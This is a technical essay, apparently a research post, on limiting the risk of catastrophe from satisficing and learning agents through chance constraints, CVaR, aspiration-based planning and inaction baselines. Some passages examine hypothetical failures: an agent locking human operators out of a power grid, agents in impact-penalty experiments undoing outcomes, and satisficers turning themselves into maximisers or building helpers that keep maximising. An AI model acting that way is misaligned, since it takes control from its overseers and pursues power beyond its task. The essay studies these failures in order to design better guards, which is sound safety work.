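Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. If one plan's loss is never greater than another's, its risk should not be greater either. Adding a guaranteed loss of 5 should add 5 to the risk. Doubling every loss should double the risk. The risk of two activities together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks, a property called *subadditivity*.

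CVaR has all four properties, while VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose two independent tasks each have a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.99, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one task causes a loss is about 1.8%, so the VaR of the pair is 1,000. A manager who approved each task by its VaR would therefore approve a pair that fails the same test. The CVaR of each task is 900, and the CVaR of the pair is about 1,008, which is below the sum of 1,800.

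Because CVaR is subadditive, a designer can bound a fleet's CVaR by limiting each agent's. If each of a thousand copies has a CVaR of at most *d*, the CVaR of their total loss is at most 1,000*d*, whether or not their failures are independent.

CVaR also works better than a chance constraint in the previous section's example, where a thousand copies each have a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. There, a chance constraint could favour copies that all fail together. Suppose each catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. In the worst 1% of cases, independent copies cause about 4.4 catastrophes on average, so the fleet's CVaR is about 4,400. Copies that share a flaw have a 0.1% chance of losing a million in total, which averages 100,000 over the worst 1% of cases. A fleet-wide CVaR limit between these figures would therefore allow the independent copies and rule out those that share a flaw. This seems right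 for harm that people can recover from one case at a time.

### When severity has only one level

Suppose a plan either causes a fixed loss *L*, with probability *p*, or loses nothing. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=L\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

If *p* is less than 1 − α, catastrophes fill only part of the tail, and the CVaR is *L* times the share they fill. Once *p* reaches 1 − α, they fill the whole tail and the CVaR cannot rise further. At α = 0.99, a plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe and a plan with a 50% chance both have a CVaR of *L*.

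For a limit *d* below *L*, the requirement that CVaR be at most *d* is therefore the same as

$$p\ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{d}{L}$$

With α = 0.99, *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 100, this means *p* ≤ 0.001, the chance constraint from the previous section. So if the catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event with a single level of severity, CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint, and the designer has to choose three numbers instead of one. If *d* is at least *L*, even a plan that is certain to cause the catastrophe passes.

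Ordinary failures also count toward the average, so a limit on CVaR can accept a plan that risks catastrophe and reject one that doesn't. In plan C, 99% of the tail consists of harmless failures, and catastrophes are rare enough to add little to the average. A plan that never causes a catastrophe but loses 12 units in 5% of its runs has a CVaR of 12, so a limit of 11 rejects it and accepts plan C. This follows from the definition of CVaR, but a designer who wanted a guard against catastrophe would probably not want it.

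One remedy is to raise α until the tail is about as rare as the catastrophe. At α = 0.9999, plan C's CVaR is 1,000 and the alternative's is still 12. Another is to limit CVaR at several confidence levels at once, which Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to do with the same formula. For example, the designer could require a CVaR of at most 100 at α = 0.99 and at most 500 at α = 0.9999. Plan C would meet only the first limit.

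Both remedies depend on knowing the shape of the far tail. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization* call even a level of 0.999 "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails. Estimating CVaR from samples also gets harder as α rises, because fewer samples fall in the tail.

### A separate scale for losses

Defining the loss from a bounded-goal agent's own utility, for example as 1 minus utility, defeats the purpose of limiting CVaR. In the three-plan example, a harmless failure and a catastrophe have the same utility, so both have a loss of 1. All three plans then have a CVaR of 1. A plan that succeeds in 99.5% of runs and causes a catastrophe in the other 0.5% has a CVaR of 0.5, which makes it look safer than plan A.

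The guard therefore needs its own loss scale, on which catastrophes are much worse than failures and losses can keep rising after the task has failed. As with the penalty in the first section, the designer has to choose how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe. If that loss is between 100 and about 9,900, a guard with a CVaR limit of 100 rejects B and allows C. Unlike a penalty, the limit applies no matter how much reward a plan brings.

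CVaR can be infinite when damage is measured on a scale with no upper limit. Suppose the damage exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, for every *x* above 1. At α = 0.99, VaR is 100, but the average damage beyond that point is infinite. If the probability falls faster, as 1/*x*², VaR is 10 and CVaR is 20. Statisticians describe the heaviness of a tail with a shape parameter, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, state that CVaR is finite only if this parameter is below 1.

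Real damage has an upper limit, if only because there is a finite amount to destroy. Capping the loss makes CVaR finite, but the result depends on the cap. In the first case, a cap of a million gives a CVaR of about 1,020, and a cap of ten billion gives about 1,940. The designer has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, even though it may never have happened.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

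So far the agent has judged each plan once, at the start. In a task with several steps, the agent learns things along the way, and Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues argue in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (2002) that this calls for a different treatment of risk. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as *time-consistent* if, at every step and whatever has happened so far, the rest of the policy is still the best choice. An agent that recalculates CVaR at each step may not have a time-consistent policy.

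Suppose an agent runs a machine that develops a fault with probability 0.02. If there is no fault, nothing is lost. If there is one, the agent can shut the machine down, at a certain loss of 400, or attempt a repair, which has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.99, the CVaR of each policy is as follows:

| When the agent calculates CVaR | Shut down | Attempt repair |
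|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 400 | 200 |
| After a fault | 400 | 1,000 |

Before the task starts, the repair policy has a 0.2% chance of a loss of 1,000, which covers a fifth of the tail. After a fault, the chance is 10%, which covers the whole tail. An agent that minimises CVaR therefore plans to attempt a repair but shuts the machine down when a fault occurs. A CVaR limit of 300 gives a worse result. The agent may start the task because the repair policy meets the limit, but after a fault neither repair nor shutdown meets it, so the agent has no permitted action.

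The opposite can happen too. Suppose a coin toss decides between a certain loss of 10 and a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000. Both have a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.99. Before the toss, however, the CVaR is 14.95, because the worst 1% of outcomes then consists entirely of losses of 10 or 1,000. A limit of 12 would therefore prevent the agent from starting the task, even though it knows the CVaR will be within the limit whichever way the coin lands. This can't happen with a chance constraint, because the probability of catastrophe before the toss is the average of the probabilities after it.

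*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) works through a similar two-stage reversal and describes two ways to avoid it. The first is precommitment, in which the agent keeps its original judgement and adjusts its confidence level as events unfold. In the machine example, a fault has a probability of 2%, so only half of the fault cases fit into the worst 1%. After a fault, the agent should therefore average over the worst half of cases (α = 0.5). The CVaR of the repair is then 200, as it was at the start, and the agent carries out its plan. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive in general. Precommitment also has the same drawback as a chance constraint that the agent applies only beforehand, because the agent knowingly accepts a 10% chance of disaster after a fault.

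### Nesting the measure

The other approach is to calculate CVaR at the last step, treat the result as the loss for the step before, and work backwards to the start. For two steps, with *S* as the state the agent observes after the first, the nested measure is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[Z\mid S]\,\big]$$

After a fault, the repair has a CVaR of 1,000. At the start, this counts as a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, so the nested CVaR of planning to repair is also 1,000, compared with 400 for shutting down. The agent therefore plans to shut down and does so. It never has to abandon a plan, and working backwards also makes the best policy easier to compute.

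Nested CVaR usually makes an agent more cautious. The repair policy has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, but its nested CVaR is the same as if catastrophe were certain. Over two steps, the measure can depend on only the worst 1% of the worst 1%, which is one case in 10,000, and over three steps on only one in a million. The result therefore depends on how many steps the designer divides the task into, and for a long task almost no policies may meet the limit. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that nested measures are hard to interpret. A nested CVaR of 100 does not mean that the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is 100.

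It also does not guarantee that this average is at most 100. In the coin-toss example, both branches have a CVaR of 10, so the nested CVaR is 10, but the CVaR of the whole task is 14.95. A designer who wants to limit the losses of whole runs therefore cannot assume that a nested limit is stricter than a limit on the CVaR of the whole task.

*Depth or Description?* (2026) reports a related problem from experiments with a nested measure in a planner that can gather information before it acts. The measure improved the worst outcomes only at the stricter risk setting, where it also somewhat reduced average performance, and it could make the worst outcomes worse when the planner gave risk little weight. An informative question splits the future into good and bad prospects, and the nested measure penalises that spread. A mildly cautious planner therefore asked fewer questions and took the bold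 action without protection. This resembles Blau's dilemma, in which a chance constraint gave information a negative value.

No choice of measure removes the conflict entirely. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only two coherent measures are time-consistent and depend solely on the probabilities of the final losses. They are the plain average, which gives the tail no extra weight, and the worst case, which rules out any plan with any chance of catastrophe.

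### Entropic risk and optimized certainty equivalents

If the designer gives up coherence, one more family becomes available. *Entropic risk* weights losses exponentially:

$$\rho_{\lambda}(Z)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Z}\right]$$

The parameter λ sets the degree of caution in entropic risk. As λ approaches 0, the measure approaches the average, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst case. Nesting entropic risk gives the same result as calculating it once for the whole task, so the agent in the machine example would have no reason to change its plan.

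For rare catastrophes, though, the exponential weights the size of the loss very heavily. With λ = 0.01 and a catastrophic loss of 1,000, entropic risk is about 0.08 for plan A, 540 for B and 116 for C. If the loss is a million, C's entropic risk is about 999,000, nearly the full loss. For a large loss *L* with probability *p*, the measure is roughly *L* − log(1/*p*)/λ, so the probability hardly matters. Cutting C's risk of catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion lowers its entropic risk only to about 997,000. Entropic risk is also infinite for the tail that falls as 1/*x*², whose CVaR was only 20. The measure suits losses within a moderate range better than losses that span many orders of magnitude.

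Both measures belong to a larger class, the *optimized certainty equivalents*. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use this form for losses:

$$\rho(Z)=\inf_{t}\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]\}$$

One can think of *t* as the loss the designer plans for, and of *g* as the penalty for departing from it. If *g* is zero for losses below *t* and rises with slope 1/(1 − α) above it, the result is CVaR. If *g*(*x*) = (*e*^(λ*x*) − 1)/λ, the result is entropic risk. The designer can choose other curves, such as one that rises more steeply once damage becomes irreversible.

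Lee and colleagues apply these measures to the losses of single steps instead of whole runs, so their tail consists of the worst steps, wherever in a run they occur. The two approaches can give very different results. For example, if every run has 1,000 equally weighted steps and exactly one is a catastrophe, then every run in the worst 1% of runs contains a catastrophe, but only a tenth of the worst 1% of steps are catastrophes.

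## Adding a limit to a satisficing agent

A satisficer with a guard accepts a plan π only if the plan is both good enough and safe enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \ge\ 0.90\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{\pi}(E)\ \le\ \delta$$

Here *U* is utility and *E* is a catastrophe during one run of the task. The agent chooses among the plans that meet both conditions. With δ = 0.001, those are again A and C, and choosing uniformly between them gives a catastrophe risk of 0.00005.

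The designer still has to decide whether the limit applies to each plan or to a random mixture of plans, how the agent chooses among qualifying plans, and what it does if no plan qualifies.

### Each plan or the mixture

A maximiser under the same limit picks C if it has to settle on a single plan. If it may randomise, it can do slightly better by sometimes running B. It raises the probability *q* of running B until the overall risk reaches the limit:

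$$0.01\,q+0.0001\,(1-q)=0.001\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{1}{11}$$

Its expected utility rises from 0.95 to about 0.952, while its risk rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. A driver may fail at most 1% of the time. The safer path has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while the other has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average cost of 15 and a failure rate of exactly 1%. The paper proves that an optimal controller never needs to mix more than two plans when there is one constraint, or more than *K* + 1 plans when there are *K* constraints.

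A satisficer has no incentive to go right up to the limit, but counting mixtures as plans can raise its risk too. Suppose it picks at random from all the mixtures of A, B and C that meet both conditions, with every mixture equally likely. Its average risk is then about 0.0005, ten times what it would be if it chose only between A and C.

Limiting only the mixture is reasonable if the designer cares about the long-run number of catastrophes, since the mixture causes as many as a single plan with a risk of 0.001. But after the draw, the agent may knowingly carry out a plan with ten times the permitted risk. An overseer who sees it running B can't tell from one run whether the draw was fair. If the agent can draw up to ten times and keep B when it comes up, it runs B 61% of the time.

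A bounded-goal agent also gains little from mixing plans, because C alone is above its threshold. Mixing helps only if no single plan qualifies. Suppose δ is 0.005 and the agent has only plan B, which is too risky, and a riskless plan that succeeds 85% of the time, which falls below the threshold. Tossing a coin between them meets both conditions, with an expected utility of 0.91 and a risk of 0.005. When the risk is a catastrophe, it seems better for the agent to report that it can't do the task than to toss a coin, so the limit should probably apply to each plan separately.

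### A penalty combined with the threshold

The designer could instead keep only the utility threshold and give catastrophe a utility of −*M*. As the first section showed, B still passes unless *M* exceeds 7, and C still passes unless *M* exceeds 500.

For a satisficer whose utility cannot exceed 1, a penalty also gives a limit that holds for every possible plan. A plan with catastrophe probability *p* succeeds with probability at most 1 − *p*, so its expected utility is at most 1 − *p* − *pM*. If this has to be at least 0.90, then

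$$p\ \le\ \frac{0.10}{1+M}$$

With *M* = 99, no plan with a risk above 0.001 can pass, but the penalty makes the permitted risk depend on how often the plan succeeds. A plan that succeeds 95% of the time can pass with a risk of up to about 0.0005, and one that succeeds 91% of the time can pass only with a risk of up to about 0.0001. The combined rule allows either plan a risk of up to 0.001.

The limit also disappears if utility has no upper bound. If success is worth 1,000, a plan with a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of about 450 and passes easily. The combined rule rejects this plan no matter how much success is worth.

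Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer penalties to constraints for a different problem, avoiding side effects that nobody has listed in advance. A constraint against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, even if people wanted one. They accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. A guard against a named catastrophe is closer to that case.

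### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig and collaborators developed a planning method that can meet both conditions at once. Their *aspiration-based agents* try to bring the expected total of some quantity to a chosen value or range, and more of that quantity need not be better.

In the simplest version the agent aims for a single value. Suppose it does a household's shopping and should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, stay at home, or take a bus that reaches the market two times in three and otherwise brings it back with nothing. At the market it buys either three apples or six. The agent proceeds as follows:

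1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action can lead to. This *feasible interval* is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus and exactly 0 for staying at home.
2. It gives each action an aspiration, the value in the action's interval that is closest to 2.5. These are 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying.
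3. It picks an under-achieving action, with an aspiration of at most 2.5, and an over-achieving one, with an aspiration of at least 2.5. Suppose it picks staying and walking.
4. It randomises between them so that the average is 2.5, which means walking with probability 5/6.
5. It passes the aspiration on to the state it reaches. If it walked, it now aims for 3 apples and buys three.

If it takes the bus instead, its aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. When it reaches the market, it therefore aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, by buying six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so the average is again 2.5.

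Heitzig and collaborators prove that the expected total matches the aspiration whenever the aspiration is feasible at the start and the agent's world model predicts the transition probabilities correctly. If the bus actually arrives only half the time, the agent averages 1.875 apples and the guarantee fails. A guard built this way also depends on the model being accurate.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* extends the method to several quantities, which can include probabilities of events if each event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. The combined rule then becomes a rectangle of acceptable results, with a success probability from 0.90 to 1 and a catastrophe probability from 0 to 0.001. To stay inside it, the agent uses three reference policies whose results form a triangle that overlaps the rectangle. It then carries the aspiration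 forward to later states, keeping it within the corresponding triangle for each state.

This guarantee covers the average over everything that might happen, including the agent's own random choices, so the risk may exceed 0.001 in some states if it is lower in others. Extreme behaviour can also produce an acceptable average. For example, an agent tasked with restoring the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet its aspiration by randomising between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The planning method is meant to avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions, and defining both outcomes as catastrophes in the guard would exclude them directly.

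### Choosing among the plans that qualify

Among plans below the limit, the combined rule ignores differences in risk, just as the plain satisficer did. Suppose the agent finds eight more plans, each with an adequate chance of success and a catastrophe risk of 0.0009. All of them qualify, and a uniform choice among the ten plans has a risk of 0.00073, about 15 times the risk with only A and C. The limit keeps this figure below 0.001 whatever plans the agent finds, but the designer may want to add a tie-breaker that favours safer plans.

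Heitzig and collaborators tried giving each action a safety score and taking the best one in another apple problem, but the results were not what they hoped for. The agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One score penalises an action if the agent's aspiration is far from the middle of that action's feasible interval. Another penalises large changes in the number of apples in one day. Both are meant to discourage extreme actions.

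| Score that the agent minimises | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of the interval | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of the day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |

Each version harvests the maximum of six on at least one day, although two a day would have been enough. The scores cover only the next step, so an agent that minimises the day's change puts off harvesting until it has to rush.

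Far-sighted scores avoid this mistake. One of them, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried. A low value means that a later malfunction could cause less disorder in the world.

Even so, the developers advise against strictly minimising any safety score or combination of scores. They expect a score to leave out something important, so an agent that minimises it is again optimising a misspecified objective. Minimising the estimated probability of catastrophe has the same drawback. It can also push the agent back towards extreme measures, since some elaborate precaution may always lower the estimate a little further.

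They suggest a soft preference instead, in which the agent picks better-scoring actions more often but not always. If the agent chooses A nine times as often as C, its risk is 0.00001, a fifth of the risk if it chose uniformly.

Part of their case for randomness is that a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Marklund and colleagues' result that random behaviour is safe gives this argument only limited support, because a plan drawn at random from those that succeed at least 90% of the time is already highly competent, and in their theorems the danger comes from competence.

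### When no plan qualifies

Raising the utility threshold to 0.96 leaves the agent with no acceptable option, because only B succeeds that often and B breaks the limit. Mixing options doesn't help, since the best mixture within the limit has an expected utility of only 0.952. To reach 0.96, the agent would have to run B half the time, at a risk of about 0.005.

If the model is known, the agent can discover this before it acts. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether any policy meets several probability requirements at once, and finds one if it exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. The policy may need both randomisation and a memory of what has happened so far, so an agent restricted to deterministic plans may find nothing even when the algorithm finds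 a solution. The paper also shows how to approximate the whole trade-off curve, which would show the designer how likely success can be at each level of risk.

The designer can then lower the threshold or drop the task. Letting the agent relax δ on its own would defeat the purpose of the limit, because the agent would do so exactly when the task is dangerous.

If the problem appears during a task, the agent needs a fallback. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes one for a reward-maximising agent. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator.

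This works much like a chance constraint. If a plan has probability *p* of leading immediately to a permanent reward of −*L*, its value is at most 1 − *p* − *pL*. The value can therefore exceed −1 only if *p* is below 2/(1 + *L*), which is 0.001 when *L* is 1,999.

The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. No computer can run their idealised agent exactly, and the result protects people only if the mentors are safe themselves. More generally, doing nothing is often a poor fallback for a guarded satisficer, because stopping halfway through a task such as landing an aircraft can itself cause a catastrophe.

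### Background risk

So far doing nothing has carried no risk. Suppose instead that the agent works on a power grid with a 0.2% chance of catastrophic failure during the task, whatever the agent does. With δ = 0.001 (0.1%), plans A, B and C all break the limit, and so does doing nothing.

Suppose the agent finds a plan that locks the human operators out of the control system. The plan succeeds 90% of the time and cuts the chance of a grid failure to 0.05%. No other plan meets both conditions, so the guard gives the agent a reason to take control of the grid.

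*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) offers a test for this kind of problem. An extra reward creates an *interference incentive* if an agent given only that reward would do better by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing. By an equivalent test, an absolute limit creates such an incentive here, because doing nothing would exceed the limit and the lockout would not.

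The usual remedy is to count only the risk that the agent adds:

$$\Pr_{\pi}(E)-\Pr_{\text{inaction}}(E)\ \le\ \delta$$

Inaction adds no risk, so it always meets this limit. Plan A qualifies again, and so does C, which adds about 0.0001. The lockout also qualifies, but the agent no longer has to choose it. A tie-breaker that rewards lower total risk would still favour the lockout, so the tie-breaker should also ignore reductions in risk. If people want the agent to make the grid safer, they can set that as its task.

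Proposed guardrails for AI systems differ in whether they limit the probability of harm itself or its increase relative to abstaining. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers rejecting an action if a cautious estimate of its probability of harm is above a threshold, which is an absolute limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference in log-odds between acting and abstaining, where the odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so its threshold limits the ratio of the two odds.

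Suppose the guardrail allows the odds of harm to rise by half. A background risk of 0.2% may rise to about 0.3%, and a risk of one in a million to only 1.5 in a million. But a background risk of 20% may rise to 27%, and if the background risk is zero, the agent may not add any risk. In the original three-plan example, this rule would reject C however small its risk. A limit on the difference seems better if the aim is to bound the number of extra catastrophes.

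Krakovna and colleagues studied the choice of baseline in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Comparing with inaction has its own difficulties. In another world, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Its actions were compared with a world where it had never acted, in which the vase would have broken. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

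A limit on added risk can produce similar offsetting. The lockout lowers the risk by 0.0015, so an agent that carries it out could then take a step that adds 0.002 and still be within the limit overall. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The earlier reduction then doesn't count toward the later step, which has to meet the limit by itself.

But doing nothing at that moment can be a strange standard. If an agent is driving a car at speed, doing nothing would almost certainly cause a crash, so almost any way of driving adds no risk by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues also count each action's delayed effects, which they predict by assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. By that measure, starting to drive counts as causing a crash. The comparison works better if the default is a safe way of stopping, such as pulling over.

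*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes another drawback of inaction baselines. In a chaotic world every action changes something, such as the weather, so an agent that is penalized for every change may do nothing. A guard largely avoids this problem, because the agent's movements hardly change the *probability* of a hurricane.

A limit on the risk an agent adds compared with its own inaction can also fail when there are several agents. Suppose two agents are about to release the same faulty update, and each would release it even if the other held back. Neither adds any risk by this measure, because the update would be released anyway. The designer has to compare what happens when all the agents act as planned with what happens when none of them act.

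### Does the guard stop a satisficer from becoming a maximiser?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains that nothing in the goal prevents this, because any plan with a higher expected utility than an acceptable plan is also acceptable.

The guard breaks this link, because a plan with higher expected utility may also have a higher risk. In the three-plan example, the guard rejects the plan "become a maximiser" because a maximising successor would run B. The agent may still become a maximiser that keeps the guard, since that successor would run C. The guard therefore rules out successors that would ignore the limit, but it does not preserve the modest goal.

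A limit also changes the earlier example of Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips from a game show. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the ten-paperclip prize carries a 1% risk. As a maximiser, Sally would win that prize half the time, so rewriting herself as one carries a 0.5% risk, which is above the limit. If she stays as she is, she expects only 8.5 paperclips. Neither option qualifies, so she needs a fallback.

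Another defence is to cap expected utility. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which wants its expected utility to fall between two values. With a range of 0.90 to 0.96, the agent rejects B, whose expected utility is 0.97. But it accepts running B 95% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which has an expected utility of about 0.92 and a catastrophe risk of 0.0095. The guard rejects this mixture. *Agents that don't become maximisers* identifies the doubly bounded satisficer's weakness as its ability to mix an extreme plan with an inefficient one.

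All this assumes that the agent can predict what its successor would do, which is easy in the three-plan example. In a complicated task, the agent may want a more capable successor because it cannot find a good plan itself, and then it has little basis for estimating the successor's risk. Armstrong's post adds that an agent with limited foresight might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it cannot work out every strategy in advance. If the guard treats an unknown risk as a small one, it will allow such a change.

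Here too, the guard's time period has to cover everything the agent leaves running. One commenter under Armstrong's post thought the real danger was that a satisficer would build a resource-gathering helper that keeps maximising after the satisficer has met its goal. If the guard covers only the time until the task is done, it doesn't limit what the helper does later.

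## Training a learner under a limit on rare harm

The agents in the examples so far knew the risk of every plan before they chose one, but a constrained reinforcement learner has to estimate it from trial runs. It tries a policy, records the reward and cost of a batch of runs, adjusts the policy and repeats, often for millions of steps. The learner therefore applies the limit to estimates of the risk, and if the harm is rare, most batches contain little evidence of how likely it is.

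### Limiting the average cost

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty that changes during training. The standard formula, which McCarthy and colleagues give in a slightly different notation, is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d)\big\}$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each batch, the training program raises λ if the average cost was above the limit *d*, and lowers it (though never below zero) if the average was below *d*. Unlike the fixed penalty in the first section, λ doesn't require the designer to guess the right value in advance.

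In the three-plan example, suppose a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and the limit on expected harm is 0.001. λ starts at 0, and the learner chooses plan B. B's expected harm is 0.01, which is above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes about 2.02, B's higher success rate no longer makes up for its extra risk, and the learner switches to plan C. C's expected harm is below the limit, so λ falls until the learner goes back to B. If each change in λ is proportional to the distance from the limit, λ falls ten times more slowly under C than it rises under B, and the learner spends about one batch in eleven on B. Its average risk is then 0.001, the same as for the random mixture in the previous section. But if training stops while the learner is choosing B, the designer is left with a plan that exceeds the limit.

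Tangri and Calliess note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) that multiplier methods put no bound on violations during training. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead. The learner uses recent runs to estimate how reward and cost would change under slightly different policies. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a recovery step that lowers the cost.

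Because each step is small, the estimates can't be very wrong, which bounds how far one update can push the expected cost above the limit. The bound gets looser as later costs are given more weight, and it assumes the learner's estimates for its current policy are exact.

### Why rare harm is harder to limit

The expected damage from a run is the damage from the current step plus the expected damage from the rest, whatever has happened before. If the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy under a limit on expected damage is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve reliably. The probability of exceeding a damage budget does not add up in this way, because one more unit of damage affects it greatly when the budget is nearly gone and hardly at all when the budget is full.

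Suppose a delivery robot works for two days. On each day it can take a shortcut that does one unit of damage, and it exceeds its budget if the total is more than one unit. A policy of taking the shortcut only on the first day, or only on the second, never exceeds the budget. But a policy halfway between them, which tosses a coin each day, takes the shortcut twice in 25% of runs and so exceeds the budget, even though its average damage is still one unit. The set of permitted policies is therefore non-convex, which means that a learner moving from one safe policy towards another can pass through unsafe ones. A robot that tosses a coin on the first day and does the opposite on the second stays within its budget, but it has to remember what it did on the first day.

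The other difficulty is that the learner sees few violations to learn from. If a policy's risk is 0.001, a batch of 1,000 runs contains one violation on average, and 37% of batches contain none. After a batch with no violations, the estimated risk is zero and the learner has no information about which actions to avoid. Tangri and Calliess measure this problem by the *relative variance* of an estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value. For a violation probability *p* and a batch of *N* runs, the relative variance is roughly 1/(*pN*). To estimate a risk of 0.001 with a typical error of 10%, the learner needs about 100,000 runs, and it needs a new estimate each time the policy changes.

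For a limit on CVaR, the relative variance is roughly 1 divided by the number of tail runs in the batch.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Lu and Yi handle the dependence on past events by having the agent track its remaining safety budget. The learner can then calculate the probability of a violation for every combination of state, remaining budget and time, working backwards from the end of the task.

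Suppose each trip the robot makes has a 10% chance of doing one unit of damage, and two trips remain. On the last trip, the chance of exceeding the budget is 0.1 if no budget is left and 0 if one unit is left. One trip earlier, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01 with one unit left, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 with none left. The chances of exceeding the budget at each trip depend only on the chance of damage on that trip and the chances of exceeding the budget at the next one.

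The learner isn't given the 10% figure, so it has to estimate it. It draws a fixed number of samples for each state and action from a simulator, and keeps every transition model that is reasonably consistent with them. At each backward step, it uses whichever of these models makes a violation most likely. If the samples are consistent with a damage probability of up to 15%, the 0.01 becomes 0.0225. The method also rounds the budget down and the costs up, so rounding can only overstate the risk. The learner uses the same set of models for every policy, so it doesn't need new samples for each one. If no policy passes, the learner reports that the problem is unresolved.

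Lu and Yi prove a bound on how many samples this takes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

$$K\left(\frac{H^{3}}{\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{H}{\rho^{2}}\right)$$

Here *K* is the number of state-action pairs, and *H* is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. With that many samples, the learner very probably returns a policy that meets the limit δ and whose reward is within ε of that of the best policy with a *safety margin* of ρ, meaning a violation probability of at most δ − ρ. The theorem covers the number of samples, not computing time. It assumes a small number of possible next states for each action and a solver that finds the best policy that passes, though the solver may be very slow.

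A probability can't be negative, so ρ can't be larger than δ, and 1/ρ² is at least 1/δ², which is a million when δ = 0.001. With 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the second term alone is then at least 10¹¹ samples, and it rises to at least 10¹⁷ when δ is one in a million. A simulator might generate 10¹¹ samples for a small problem, but it is very unlikely to generate 10¹⁷.

Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so no learner can do much better on all problems of this kind. But such a bound concerns the hardest problems, and the theorem fixes the margin ρ but not δ, so the hardest problems may be ones with a large δ and a small margin. Rare events may therefore be easier than the formula suggests. For example, telling a fixed policy with a risk of 0.001 from one with a risk of 0.0005 takes tens of thousands of runs, not millions. It seems safest to read 1/δ² as guaranteed to be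 enough for this method, but not as necessary for every rare limit.

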